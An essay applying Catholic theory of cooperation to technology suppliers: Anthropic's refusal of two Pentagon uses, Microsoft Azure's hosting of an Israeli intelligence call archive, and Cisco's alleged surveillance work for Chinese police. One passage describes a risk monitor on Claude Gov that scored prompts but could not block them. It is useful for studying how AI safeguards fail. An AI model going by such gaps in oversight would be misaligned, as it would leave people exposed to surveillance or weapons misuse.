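The scholars base their argument against autonomous weapons on the Catholic theory of just war, which requires that an attack be proportionate to its military purpose and spare people who are not fighting. They argue that a human must make both judgments in each case, because they take practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern matching". An autonomous weapon removes the human judgment, so they conclude that it could never meet the conditions for a just use of force.

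This argument is convincing for a machine that decides for itself how many bystanders may be killed to hit a target. It is less convincing for a weapon that an officer sends to an empty stretch of sea for one hour to attack any warship it finds, because the officer has already judged, for that place and hour, whether the attack is proportionate and whether civilians are at risk. The scholars object to weapons without "meaningful human oversight", so how much they forbid depends on what counts as meaningful.

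On surveillance, they argue that private communication exists for the sake of human relationships, and that a government that collects it for other purposes treats people as sources of data. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest and most local competent body should make a decision. Mass surveillance gives a distant central authority the power to judge people whose lives it knows nothing about, and it weakens the local governments and police who know them better.

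The subsidiarity argument is narrower than the privacy argument. It counts against surveillance by the Pentagon but much less against a town that watches its own residents with the same software, whereas the privacy argument applies to both.

The scholars are stricter than Anthropic about weapons, as they point out. Amodei objects to autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough, so his objection would lapse if the models improved enough, whereas the scholars would refuse even perfectly reliable ones. Their reasoning about privacy is also stricter than Anthropic's policy, though they don't say so. If mass surveillance violates human dignity, it violates the dignity of foreigners too, but Anthropic's exclusion protects only Americans.

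Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Catholic theologians later urged the full court to rehear the case. In their March brief, the theologians explain why the two uses are wrong, but not why it would be wrong to sell a general-purpose product to someone who might put it to those uses. The theory of cooperation is meant to answer that question, but the brief never mentions formal or material cooperation.

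### What a usage limit changes

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were contract terms that it could not enforce technically. It would have supplied the same model to the same buyer with or without them. The limits might still change what Anthropic was doing, how close its help came to any wrongdoing, or how much it knew.

Suppose that a shopkeeper's receipts say "not for use in burglaries", and a customer won't buy a ladder until the shopkeeper crosses the words out. If the shopkeeper agrees, he still doesn't want a burglary, so he is at most a material cooperator. But unlike a shopkeeper who never mentioned burglary, he has given permission for something, and on a point that this customer cared enough to argue about. Removing the limit therefore changes the act somewhat, because a sale includes what the seller agrees to. It doesn't make the cooperation formal, because permitting a use is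 not the same as intending it. The customer may simply have found the words insulting, and the Pentagon may have cared more about not taking rules from a supplier than about either of the forbidden uses.

A limit changes the probability of the wrong, but it does not make the supplier's help more remote. The wrong never happens if the buyer keeps its promise to respect the limit, but if the buyer breaks that promise, the supplier's model is as close to the wrong as it would have been without the limit.

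How proximate the supplier's help is depends on the use. The D.C. Circuit described a possible use in which Claude identifies a target, decides that it meets the conditions for an attack and launches the weapon. No commander's decision would come between the model's choice and the attack, as one did in the Maven strike of 2019. The supplier's help would still be mediate, because officials would have chosen to deploy the weapon, but it would be about as proximate as supplying a means can be. In surveillance, the answer depends on which act is wrong. If the wrong is arresting an innocent person, several people probably have to act on the model's output first. If reading everybody's messages is already wrong, as the theologians think, the model does the reading itself.

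Without a right to inspect, a supplier cannot know for itself whether the buyer is keeping to its limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could have learned of a breach only from somebody else. But the Pentagon had insisted for months on removing these two limits in particular, so Anthropic could not claim that it had never considered the uses they ruled out. Neither could OpenAI, which signed after the dispute had become public.

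If Anthropic sincerely opposed the excluded uses, it would have been at most a material cooperator in any breach. Good uses of the model, such as translating documents or defending networks, would be a serious reason for supplying it despite the risk of a breach. Anthropic would still need a separate justification for the uses it permitted.

### Supplying it for any lawful use

Selling to a government without restricting how it uses the product is not formal cooperation. Companies sell governments trucks and office software on those terms, and nobody thinks the companies intend everything governments do with them. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" lets lawmakers decide what it will help with, which is reasonable where the law forbids most of what is seriously wrong.

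Amodei argued that the law does not yet protect people from surveillance that uses AI. An agency may lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about a person that no analyst would have had time to put together. The law could be lax about this because the work was impractical, but AI models remove that protection even though the law has not changed. If Amodei is right, requiring that use be lawful is a weak safeguard where the new technology matters most. A supplier who knows this needs a better reason for going ahead than one who sells the agency ordinary office equipment.

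What a supplier's engineers do may matter more than the contract its lawyers write. An engineer who tunes a model to choose targets better without supervision intends it to choose them, just as Helen, Grisez's secretary, intended the lies she improved to succeed. If such weapons are wrong, this is formal cooperation, whatever the contract permits. Improving the same model's Arabic spelling is far from formal cooperation.

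Hegseth's ultimatum also affects how to judge a supplier who gives in. The threatened loss was much larger than the contract, since the label also put off other customers. A company that accepted the terms to avoid ruin would have a stronger reason than one that only wanted the work. That reason might excuse material help, but it would not excuse tuning a model for a wrongful purpose, just as fear for his job did not excuse the servant with the ladder. OpenAI did not face the same public ultimatum, so its justification would have to rest mainly on the good it expected the work to do.

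### Relying on the buyer's law and on safeguards

OpenAI's arrangement permitted lawful uses and included conditions and technical safeguards. The condition on weapons depended on existing law and Pentagon policy. If the Pentagon dropped its own requirement for human control and no law imposed one, the condition as published would no longer forbid anything. A company that relies on this condition is trusting the Pentagon not to change its policy.

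Such a term is still useful because it turns a rule that only the government could enforce into a promise to the supplier, which can complain or end the contract if the government breaks it. But for someone who thinks autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, as the fourteen scholars do, the term does not cover the case that matters, in which a government makes them lawful.

Unlike a promise, a technical safeguard can withhold the supplier's help at the moment of misuse, without anyone having to detect a breach. If a model reliably refused to track a list of American protesters, for example, its supplier would hardly be cooperating in that use at all. But this requires a safeguard that can refuse. Lin's findings describe a monitor on Claude Gov that scored the risk of each prompt but could not interfere, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Such a monitor protects nobody unless someone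 at the Pentagon acts on the scores.

In a memo to staff that The Information, a technology news site, published in March, Amodei reportedly called the safety layer in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the contract, and the memo alone does not show how well OpenAI's safeguards work. But he was right that the safeguards have to be judged by whether they could stop the Pentagon from doing something it wanted to do.

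The September ruling makes effective safeguards harder to sell. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing things the department considered "contractually authorized and necessary". Safeguards the Pentagon has agreed to would not raise that fear in the same way. But the Pentagon is unlikely to agree to safeguards that block something it wants, and a supplier that adds them anyway now risks being labeled a supply chain risk.

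### Who should decide what is lawful

Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to dictate to the military. Joel Thayer makes the same objection more carefully in a statement from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). He says a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, people accountable to voters should set the terms of war.

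This is a good argument against letting a company direct the army, but a company can decline to supply something without directing anyone, as Thayer accepts. Amodei had said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had offered several times to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's two exclusions were there from the start, not added once it was embedded, and the Pentagon wanted to change them.

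Thayer's point is stronger when applied to an arrangement described by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if the company proposed this, it was a bad idea for both sides. An officer shouldn't have to telephone a supplier in the middle of an attack. A flat exclusion also keeps the supplier out of the decision, whereas a supplier who approves a particular attack is much more closely involved in it than one who sold a model the year before.

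Suppliers have a reason to defer to elected officials' authority when the facts are secret or the moral question is close. But that authority doesn't settle whether the supplier's help is wrong, just as a lawful order didn't settle whether firing was wrong for the soldiers whom the American bishops told not to fire on cities. Their authority is also weaker for mass surveillance at home than for choosing targets abroad, because the people under surveillance are the voters who are supposed to hold the officials to account.

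### A selective line

Anthropic refused two uses but kept supplying the military for many others. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court said in its April order that the Pentagon had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, while Claude was still in the Pentagon's systems during the phase-out. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (June 2026) reported that Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school at Minab.

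Critics can fairly say that Anthropic objected to possible harms while it kept helping with attacks that actually took place. Under the theory of cooperation, though, help with each wrong is judged separately, so a company can consistently supply an army for some purposes and refuse to supply it for others.

The exclusions don't justify the rest of the work. If the Minab strike was gross carelessness and Claude helped to plan it, Anthropic's help was material and perhaps quite close, and neither exclusion covered it. Amodei stressed that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. This was meant to reassure the Pentagon and may have done so, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about cooperation. Michael's complaint that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an operation rested on one unnamed executive's remark to another supplier. Amodei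 had told the Pentagon before the ban, and so before the Iran war, that the company had no objection. In this tradition, asking what one's product is used for is part of acting responsibly. A supplier that cannot see how its product is used and has promised not to ask is badly placed to judge whether its reasons for helping are still good enough.

### When people disagree about the wrong

The theory of cooperation assumes that the principal's act is wrong. People, including some Catholics, dispute this in the case of autonomous weapons. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes two parts of his identity as on opposite sides of a moral battlefield.

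The theory still gives conditional answers. If autonomous weapons are wrong, a supplier who tunes models for them cooperates formally, and a supplier of general models probably cooperates materially. If they are not wrong, neither supplier is cooperating in wrongdoing. The supplier's opinion doesn't settle whether they are wrong. George, Grisez's police officer, presumably saw nothing wrong with the abortions he wanted to see performed, but Grisez still counts him as a formal cooperator. A sincere mistake may lessen a person's guilt without changing what he is helping to do.

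This is not much help to someone who is unsure. Oderberg thinks that people in real doubt should refuse, but he was writing about doubt over whether a reason for helping is good enough. If every supplier refused whenever thoughtful people disagreed about a weapon, no democracy could buy weapons. It seems more reasonable to look for an objection that does not depend on the disputed question.

Anthropic had a reason to refuse that did not depend on opposing autonomous weapons in general. Almost everybody agrees that it is wrong to launch a weapon that can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, including people who would accept a weapon that could. A company that knows its product is unreliable can refuse to sell it for a particular use without objecting to the use itself. The Pentagon could answer that it tests every model itself and doesn't need the maker's opinion, but its own case against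 Anthropic included the claim that AI models are black boxes. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, from Bloomberg Government, reports that Judge Katsas worried at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable". If that is a good reason to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, it is an even better reason not to let a model decide whom to kill.

The surveillance exclusion depends more on a moral view, because a system that reads everyone's messages accurately might be worse than one that makes mistakes. But the dispute here is narrower, since few people openly defend mass surveillance of their own country, and the disagreement is mostly about which programmes count.

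### A rival within hours

These events strongly support the argument of George's older colleague. Hegseth said that he had other suppliers, and one signed an agreement the day Anthropic was shut out. If all that matters is whether the Pentagon would have a capable language model for any lawful use, Anthropic's refusal made no difference.

Anthropic was harder to replace than this suggests. Hegseth threatened to compel the company, which a customer who could easily buy elsewhere would not do. Michael was still negotiating after the formal designation. In April, according to the news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with exceptional cybersecurity skills. In the theologians' terms, Anthropic's help was dispensable for most purposes but not all.

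Some invented numbers illustrate the refusal's effect on surveillance. Suppose that without a limit there is a 10 per cent chance that the Pentagon would use a model for mass surveillance of Americans, that a limit cuts this to 2 per cent, and that the surveillance would do 100 units of harm. While Claude is the only suitable model, the limit prevents an expected 8 units of harm. Once an equally good model is available without a limit, the Pentagon can use that one instead, and Anthropic's limit prevents almost no harm.

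This assumes that the rival's terms would have been the same whatever Anthropic did. In George's story, the other chemist's zeal is fixed before George decides, but OpenAI negotiated during a public quarrel about these same two uses. It obtained wording on both, and strengthened the surveillance wording after the criticism. If the quarrel caused that change, and the new wording cut the chance of mass surveillance from 10 per cent to 8, Anthropic's refusal prevented 2 units of expected harm even though a rival replaced it at once. Nobody can be sure that the quarrel caused the change, because OpenAI presented the limits as its own principles and might have asked for them anyway.

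OpenAI got the work, under terms that bind the Pentagon to little more than the Pentagon's own rules on weapons, and to somewhat more than those rules on surveillance. Anthropic kept all its exclusions, but the Pentagon was removing its product. The Pentagon got access for any lawful use from at least one leading company and conceded some wording in return.

Anthropic's refusal changed the public debate more than the Pentagon's supply of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. 149 former judges and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed briefs supporting it. AFPI says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government. The employees' brief could start one of Glover's spirals, in which each refusal makes the next easier, an effect that a calculation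 about one contract would miss.

Punishing one refusal can also discourage others. The government answered Anthropic's refusal with a supply-risk label that, by the company's account, cost billions, and a court has upheld the label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right. A smaller supplier that would have asked for limits in 2025 may now decide not to ask. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, the loss of such requests could outweigh whatever Anthropic's refusal gained in OpenAI's contract. If it reverses the ruling, suppliers will be able to refuse a term while risking little more than the contract itself.

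## Microsoft's cloud and Israeli military surveillance

Microsoft had rented storage and AI services to the Israeli military for years when journalists reported in August 2025 that an intelligence unit was using them to keep recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had not known what the military was storing or what it wanted to use the services for. Anthropic, by contrast, could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude but knew which uses the Pentagon wanted. Whether Microsoft's ignorance excuses it depends on why it didn't know.

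### The archive of phone calls

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the American National Security Agency, moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Azure rents out storage and computing power in Microsoft's data centres. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine conducted the investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relying on 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents.

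By their account, Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customized area of Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects, but with Azure it began to keep the calls of millions, under the slogan "a million calls an hour".

Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands. Using the Guardian's conversion rate, that would be about 140 million hours of audio, or about 25 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the two territories.

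Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the archive. The army says it acts within international law to counter terrorism.

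Whether Microsoft helped with a wrong depends on whether a security service may record a whole population to find a few attackers. Microsoft can't say that it may, because its own terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. If such recording is wrong, Microsoft's help was material and fairly close to the wrong, because an archive of calls needs storage.

### Two reviews

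Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. The AP also found that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023, Fortune reported. For the review, Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed anyone in Gaza or that the defence ministry had broken its terms. It also said it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

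After the August investigation, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for another review. On 25 September the company disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of the ministry used. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He said Microsoft had not opened the ministry's files, because it promises its customers privacy. The reviewers had searched only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails.

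In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after headquarters investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry. Microsoft France took over the subsidiary's management. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the investigators had asked whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about what the ministry was doing.

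Microsoft closed the matter in June with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged and did not mention the departures. The company promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, regular policy reviews, better guidance for staff and a portal for anonymous reports. It still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI translation.

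### When ignorance excuses

Catholic theologians call ignorance invincible if a person could not have overcome it by taking reasonable care, and vincible if he could have. Invincible ignorance excuses him, but vincible ignorance excuses him only partly or not at all, because he is to blame for not knowing. The care he owes depends on what is at stake, so a hunter must identify what is moving behind a bush before he fires. Someone who avoids finding out so that he can carry on has affected ignorance, which Thomas Aquinas thought could make a sin worse.

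A shopkeeper who sells a ladder to a stranger at noon need not ask what it is for. But if the stranger comes at midnight, asks for a ladder that will reach a particular bedroom window, and starts to explain why, the shopkeeper may say he would rather not hear the rest. The shopkeeper is then still only a material cooperator, but he has to justify the sale as if he had heard the whole explanation.

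People in different parts of Microsoft knew different things. An intelligence source told the journalists that Microsoft's Israeli staff were not supposed to know exactly what Unit 8200 was storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The unit had told them it had run out of room for audio files, and some of the engineers on the project had served in the unit. If the source is right, the Israeli staff either knew what the unit was storing or avoided finding out.

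Headquarters has a better case. Microsoft says that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes and that the company's work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. But the unit was an eavesdropping agency, which mostly holds other people's communications, and the Guardian reports that it told Microsoft it meant to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure. Headquarters therefore had good reason to ask whose communications these were and how many people the unit was recording. Microsoft staff did not mention Palestinians in their summaries of the 2021 meeting.

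By May 2025 ignorance was a poor excuse. The Associated Press had already made the main allegation, and some of the evidence was in Microsoft's own records, where reviewers found it within six weeks of starting their second search. In Microsoft's defence, the Guardian's later allegations were more precise than the AP's. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, adds that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". That helps excuse executives whom the subsidiary misled, but investigators should expect people to say little about their own misconduct.

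Microsoft's promise not to read customers' files is a good rule. Hospitals and banks rely on it, and breaking it here would have meant Microsoft staff listening to the same private calls. The promise excuses Microsoft for not knowing what was in any particular recording. But without opening any files, a supplier can see who the customer is, how much it stores and whether it is buying transcription and translation. It can also ask the customer.

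*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that when engineers, commanders and politicians share responsibility for a system, each can evade it. The article is strongly partisan, but something similar seems to have happened inside Microsoft, where the staff who could guess what the unit was doing did not set company policy. Microsoft could prevent this by making one senior person responsible for finding out what each intelligence customer is doing.

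Warnings also make ignorance harder to excuse. In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, signed a letter with Amnesty International and others that set out allegations about surveillance and targeting. On 7 December 2026 Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced that a coalition of legal groups had sent Microsoft's executives a second formal warning. The same day, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026), two organizations asked the Dutch data protection authority to examine Microsoft's storage of Palestinians' data. They were concerned about an Israeli military app that runs in a Dutch Microsoft data centre and tracks Palestinians' movements. These are campaigners' allegations, and Microsoft may have answers to them, but it can no longer claim that nobody had raised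 the question. In September 2025 it declined to tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

### Foreseeable military uses

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, apply a similar standard without the theology. They ask what developers of civilian AI owe when other people use it in conflicts, and they leave out systems designed for security work. In their view, a developer is responsible for uses it could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not it did foresee them. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But if a villain has built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, and you have never heard of it, you are not to blame for the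 death.

Trusilo and Danks think that military use of commercial AI is as foreseeable as the rock's landing. Earlier civilian inventions such as lasers and engines also found military uses, but AI can improve almost every other technology. Armies and armed groups will use it in combat and in support work, which includes sifting data from mobile phones. Such use may turn civilian systems into military targets. Governments and others will also use AI for hostile acts short of war, such as spreading disinformation. Developers therefore bear some responsibility by default, and Trusilo and Danks propose three precautions that can reduce or remove it:

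- Before release, developers should compare how well novices and experts perform with the system, for example college students and military commanders, to learn how much it adds to an untrained person's ability to plan an attack.
- They should put hidden watermarks in a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and in its outputs, so that they can trace a model that turns up in a conflict.
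- They should monitor their systems for conflict-related use and report it through a channel that governments run.

Testing and watermarks would hardly have helped with Azure, because Microsoft already knew that its transcription service could transcribe phone calls, and the servers holding the calls could be identified without a watermark. Monitoring would have helped, but Microsoft's privacy promise limits it. Trusilo and Danks reject privacy objections because companies already make money from their users' data. That argument is fair against an advertising company, but it is weak against a cloud provider whose customers pay it to leave their data alone. Reporting to a government would also do little good when that government is the customer.

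The duty to inquire demands less in some ways, because it doesn't make developers answerable for every military use they could imagine. Almost any AI company can foresee that some army will use its products, but that doesn't help it decide whether to sell to Unit 8200. Under the Catholic method, a developer considers the particular customer and the particular use.

It demands more in another way. Trusilo and Danks treat the precautions as something that can absolve a developer, whereas a supplier that inquires only learns what it would be helping with, and must then decide whether its reasons for helping are good enough. A company that monitored a customer carefully, learned that the customer was storing a population's phone calls and kept hosting them would be more to blame than before it found out. Trusilo and Danks would probably agree, since the company in their example restricts access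 after tracing a disinformation campaign to its model.

### Thousands of small contributions

Most of the people whose work or money supported the archive contributed far less to it than the engineers on the project. They include technicians who cooled the Dutch data centre, programmers who fixed bugs in storage software that every customer uses, and the many customers whose payments funded Azure. If any one of them had stopped, the archive would have continued unchanged.

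Some employees still felt responsible. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference and shouted about "Israeli war crimes" and Azure. SecurityWeek reported that by September more than a dozen employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests. One of them, Hossam Nasr, called the decision to disable services an unprecedented win but complained that most of the military's contract remained. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reports that a technician in Italy resigned over Unit 8200 and told colleagues that they have "the power and the responsibility" because they build Microsoft's technology.

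The technician was right that they have power if enough of them act together, as they did at Google. It is harder to show that each of them is responsible. The philosopher Christopher Kutz tried to do so in *Complicity* (2000), which Farrell summarizes. Kutz rejects the individualistic view that a person is accountable for a harm only if his act made a difference to it and he had some control over it. On that view, if somebody else did the harm, he must have induced or forced them to do it. This makes it hard to hold the airmen who bombed Dresden in February 1945 accountable, because so many took part that none of them made much difference. Kutz argues that intentionally taking part in the joint attack is enough to make each airman accountable for what they did together.

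This works well for an engineer who knew what the unit wanted and helped build its part of Azure. It does not work for an engineer on another product, who works for Microsoft but has not joined a surveillance project.

In *Market Complicity and Christian Ethics*, Barrera tries to go further. Many economic harms come from acts that seem harmless one at a time. Farmers who put antibiotics in animal feed, for example, together make bacteria resistant to medicines that save lives. Barrera argues that people are still accountable when their contributions are tiny and the harm would happen without them. He thinks the Catholic principle can't explain why, partly because it has no theory of causation, so he borrows one from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. He takes the idea of a "quasi-participatory" intention from Kutz. In his view, people who trade in a market mean to profit from it and keep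 it going, so they share responsibility for the harm it does even though they never joined a plan to cause it.

Barrera distinguishes hard complicity, which people could have avoided, from soft complicity, which they could not. He thinks hard complicity is always blameworthy, but soft complicity only if people do nothing to relieve the harm. By his reasoning, a hospital that can't safely move its records off Azure might owe some help to the people in the archive. A student who could easily keep her photographs elsewhere would be more blameworthy.

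Farrell replies that if everyone in a market shares this intention, everyone is equally responsible for its harms, however decently they trade. Farrell also thinks Barrera's distinction between avoidable and unavoidable complicity adds nothing, because a person who contributes needlessly already lacks a proportionate reason. Farrell holds that people answer only for harms they can foresee and avoid. Someone who lights a candle to read by isn't responsible for everything other people light from it, but must stop anyone they see using it to light dynamite. Consumers can't investigate everything they buy, so they should choose a few causes, perhaps guided by current campaigns. They should also help people the market harms, but out of solidarity rather than shared blame.

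Farrell is persuasive that the hospital has not wronged Palestinians by storing X-rays, though it may have good reasons to help them. His point about foresight is a weaker defense of Azure's customers, since anyone could read about the archive after August 2025. A particular unit ran the archive on purpose, so it differs from the market harms that worried Barrera, and the old principle fits it fairly well. A customer who knows about the archive and keeps paying Microsoft is a material cooperator, but the cooperation is so remote that the trouble of moving is reason enough to stay.

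The sums are also tiny relative to Microsoft's revenue. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If that meant $500 million, the unit would have provided about 36 cents of every $1,000 of Microsoft's revenue, based on 2025 revenue of roughly $280 billion. Kutz would say that the size of the share doesn't matter, and he is right about the engineers on the project. The Catholic writers agree about the engineers for a different reason. Oderberg counts the steps between the help and the wrong, and sharing the work among a hundred colleagues does not add a step.

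### Moving the data

Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that the unit moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August investigation, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services, though neither the army nor Amazon would comment. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told reporters they had backed up the data beforehand and that the cut-off did "no damage" to the army's capabilities. The officials had an obvious motive for saying so, but the speed of the move makes their claim plausible.

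The replacement argument is strongest here, because the archive probably survived intact and the expected effect of withdrawing was close to zero. Withdrawing may even have made things slightly worse. While the recordings were in the Netherlands, European regulators could in principle reach them. Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel, under a government programme called Nimbus, to keep official data out of foreign regulators' reach. If the recordings are now in one of those centres, the Dutch authority can do little about them.

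Refusing in 2021 might have achieved more. The unit had alternatives even then, and one source said it would have been much cheaper to buy its own servers. But some of its members disliked storing secrets abroad, and Sariel had to push the project through. If the archive does 10 units of harm a month, a refusal in 2021 that delayed it by a year would have prevented 120 units, while a week's interruption in 2025 would have prevented between 2 and 3. By 2025 the unit had the recordings and years of experience in running the system, and it could take both to a competitor. A supplier is easiest to replace after it has helped to build the system, so the most useful of Microsoft's promised changes is probably the stricter check before it signs a contract.

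Berger asks whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should also worry about the government's use of Word and Excel. Under the theory of cooperation, ordinary business reasons fairly clearly justify selling a word processor, because it is remote from the recording of phone calls and very easy to replace. Azure, by contrast, stored the actual archive of calls.

Berger also warns that governments may stop relying on private companies that can cut them off. There are already some signs of this. JNS reported in May 2026 that the defence ministry would probably renew its Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale and had moved some of its cloud systems to Amazon and Google. Other suppliers may conclude that withdrawing their services would lose them customers without protecting anyone.

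But after the exposure, the next supplier would know what the unit was storing. Microsoft could say, with some justification, that nobody at headquarters had understood this, a defense Amazon would not have if it took the recordings after August 2025.

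## Cisco's network for the Chinese police

Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that began in China in the early 1990s, sued Cisco Systems in 2011, accusing it of helping the Chinese police to find and torture them. Cisco is a Californian maker of computer networking equipment. Microsoft said it had not understood what its Israeli customer was doing with storage that it rents to anyone, whereas Cisco was accused of knowing what its Chinese customer wanted and building it to order. The case against Cisco effectively ended in June 2026 without any court deciding whether the allegations were true.

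### What the plaintiffs alleged

The most detailed account of the accusations is in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true because Cisco had asked for the case to be dismissed before trial.

By the plaintiffs' account, 70 to 100 million people practised Falun Gong by 1999. That year the Chinese Communist Party called for a *douzheng* ("violent struggle") against them, a term it used for campaigns against people it regarded as enemies. The Party created an agency, Office 610, to persecute believers. The Party and the police also wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to identify believers from their internet use and record their addresses, purchases, contacts and families. China did not have the technology to build it, so the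 Party and the police approached Western companies.

The plaintiffs say that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, discussed the system with China's president several times from 1998, and that Cisco handed out brochures at Beijing trade shows offering help with the *douzheng*. In 2001 the police chose Cisco to submit a high-level design. Engineers in San Jose then allegedly wrote a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that identify Falun Gong users, and connected police databases across the country so that officers could track a believer from detection through interrogation to surveillance after release. Cisco also allegedly marketed an email tool as able to spot pictures that believers forwarded to each other, sent out new signatures with its regular software updates, and trained police and Office 610 agents to use the system.

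The plaintiffs, thirteen Chinese nationals and one American, said the police had used the system to identify them or their relatives. One man died from a beating in detention. The plaintiffs quoted a former Office 610 agent who called the technology the "essential means" of managing information about three of them.

Some evidence comes from outside the lawsuit. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Cisco said in a 2008 presentation, reviewed by the Associated Press, that its products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. In other presentations, Cisco described that material as a "threat".

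### Cisco's answer

Cisco has denied since 2011 that it customizes products to help with repression, and says it sells China the same equipment as other countries. If that is true, most of the case against it fails. In court, however, the company mainly argued that the plaintiffs had no legal claim even if their allegations were true.

One argument for Cisco was that American export rules require a licence to sell police batons, whips and shields to China, but not networking equipment, and that the company was entitled to rely on this. The Ninth Circuit replied that rules which do not cover networking equipment cannot protect a company that sells it for a criminal purpose. Officials who let companies export routers have not approved software for recognizing the followers of a religion. Cisco has a better argument about how much it is to blame, since the Associated Press found that administrations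 of both parties had encouraged American companies to help build China's surveillance systems.

Cisco also argued that the police could have used its tools lawfully, that it had not specifically directed its help towards any crime, and that the case was really about events in China.

### The two rulings

A district court dismissed the case in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit revived most of it in 2023. The U.S. Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal courts over violations of international law. In 2004 the Court had let judges recognize new kinds of claim under the statute in limited circumstances, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that they cannot recognize any. The American plaintiff had also sued two executives under a 1991 law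 that allows suits against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The Court held that this law does not cover people who only help the torturer.

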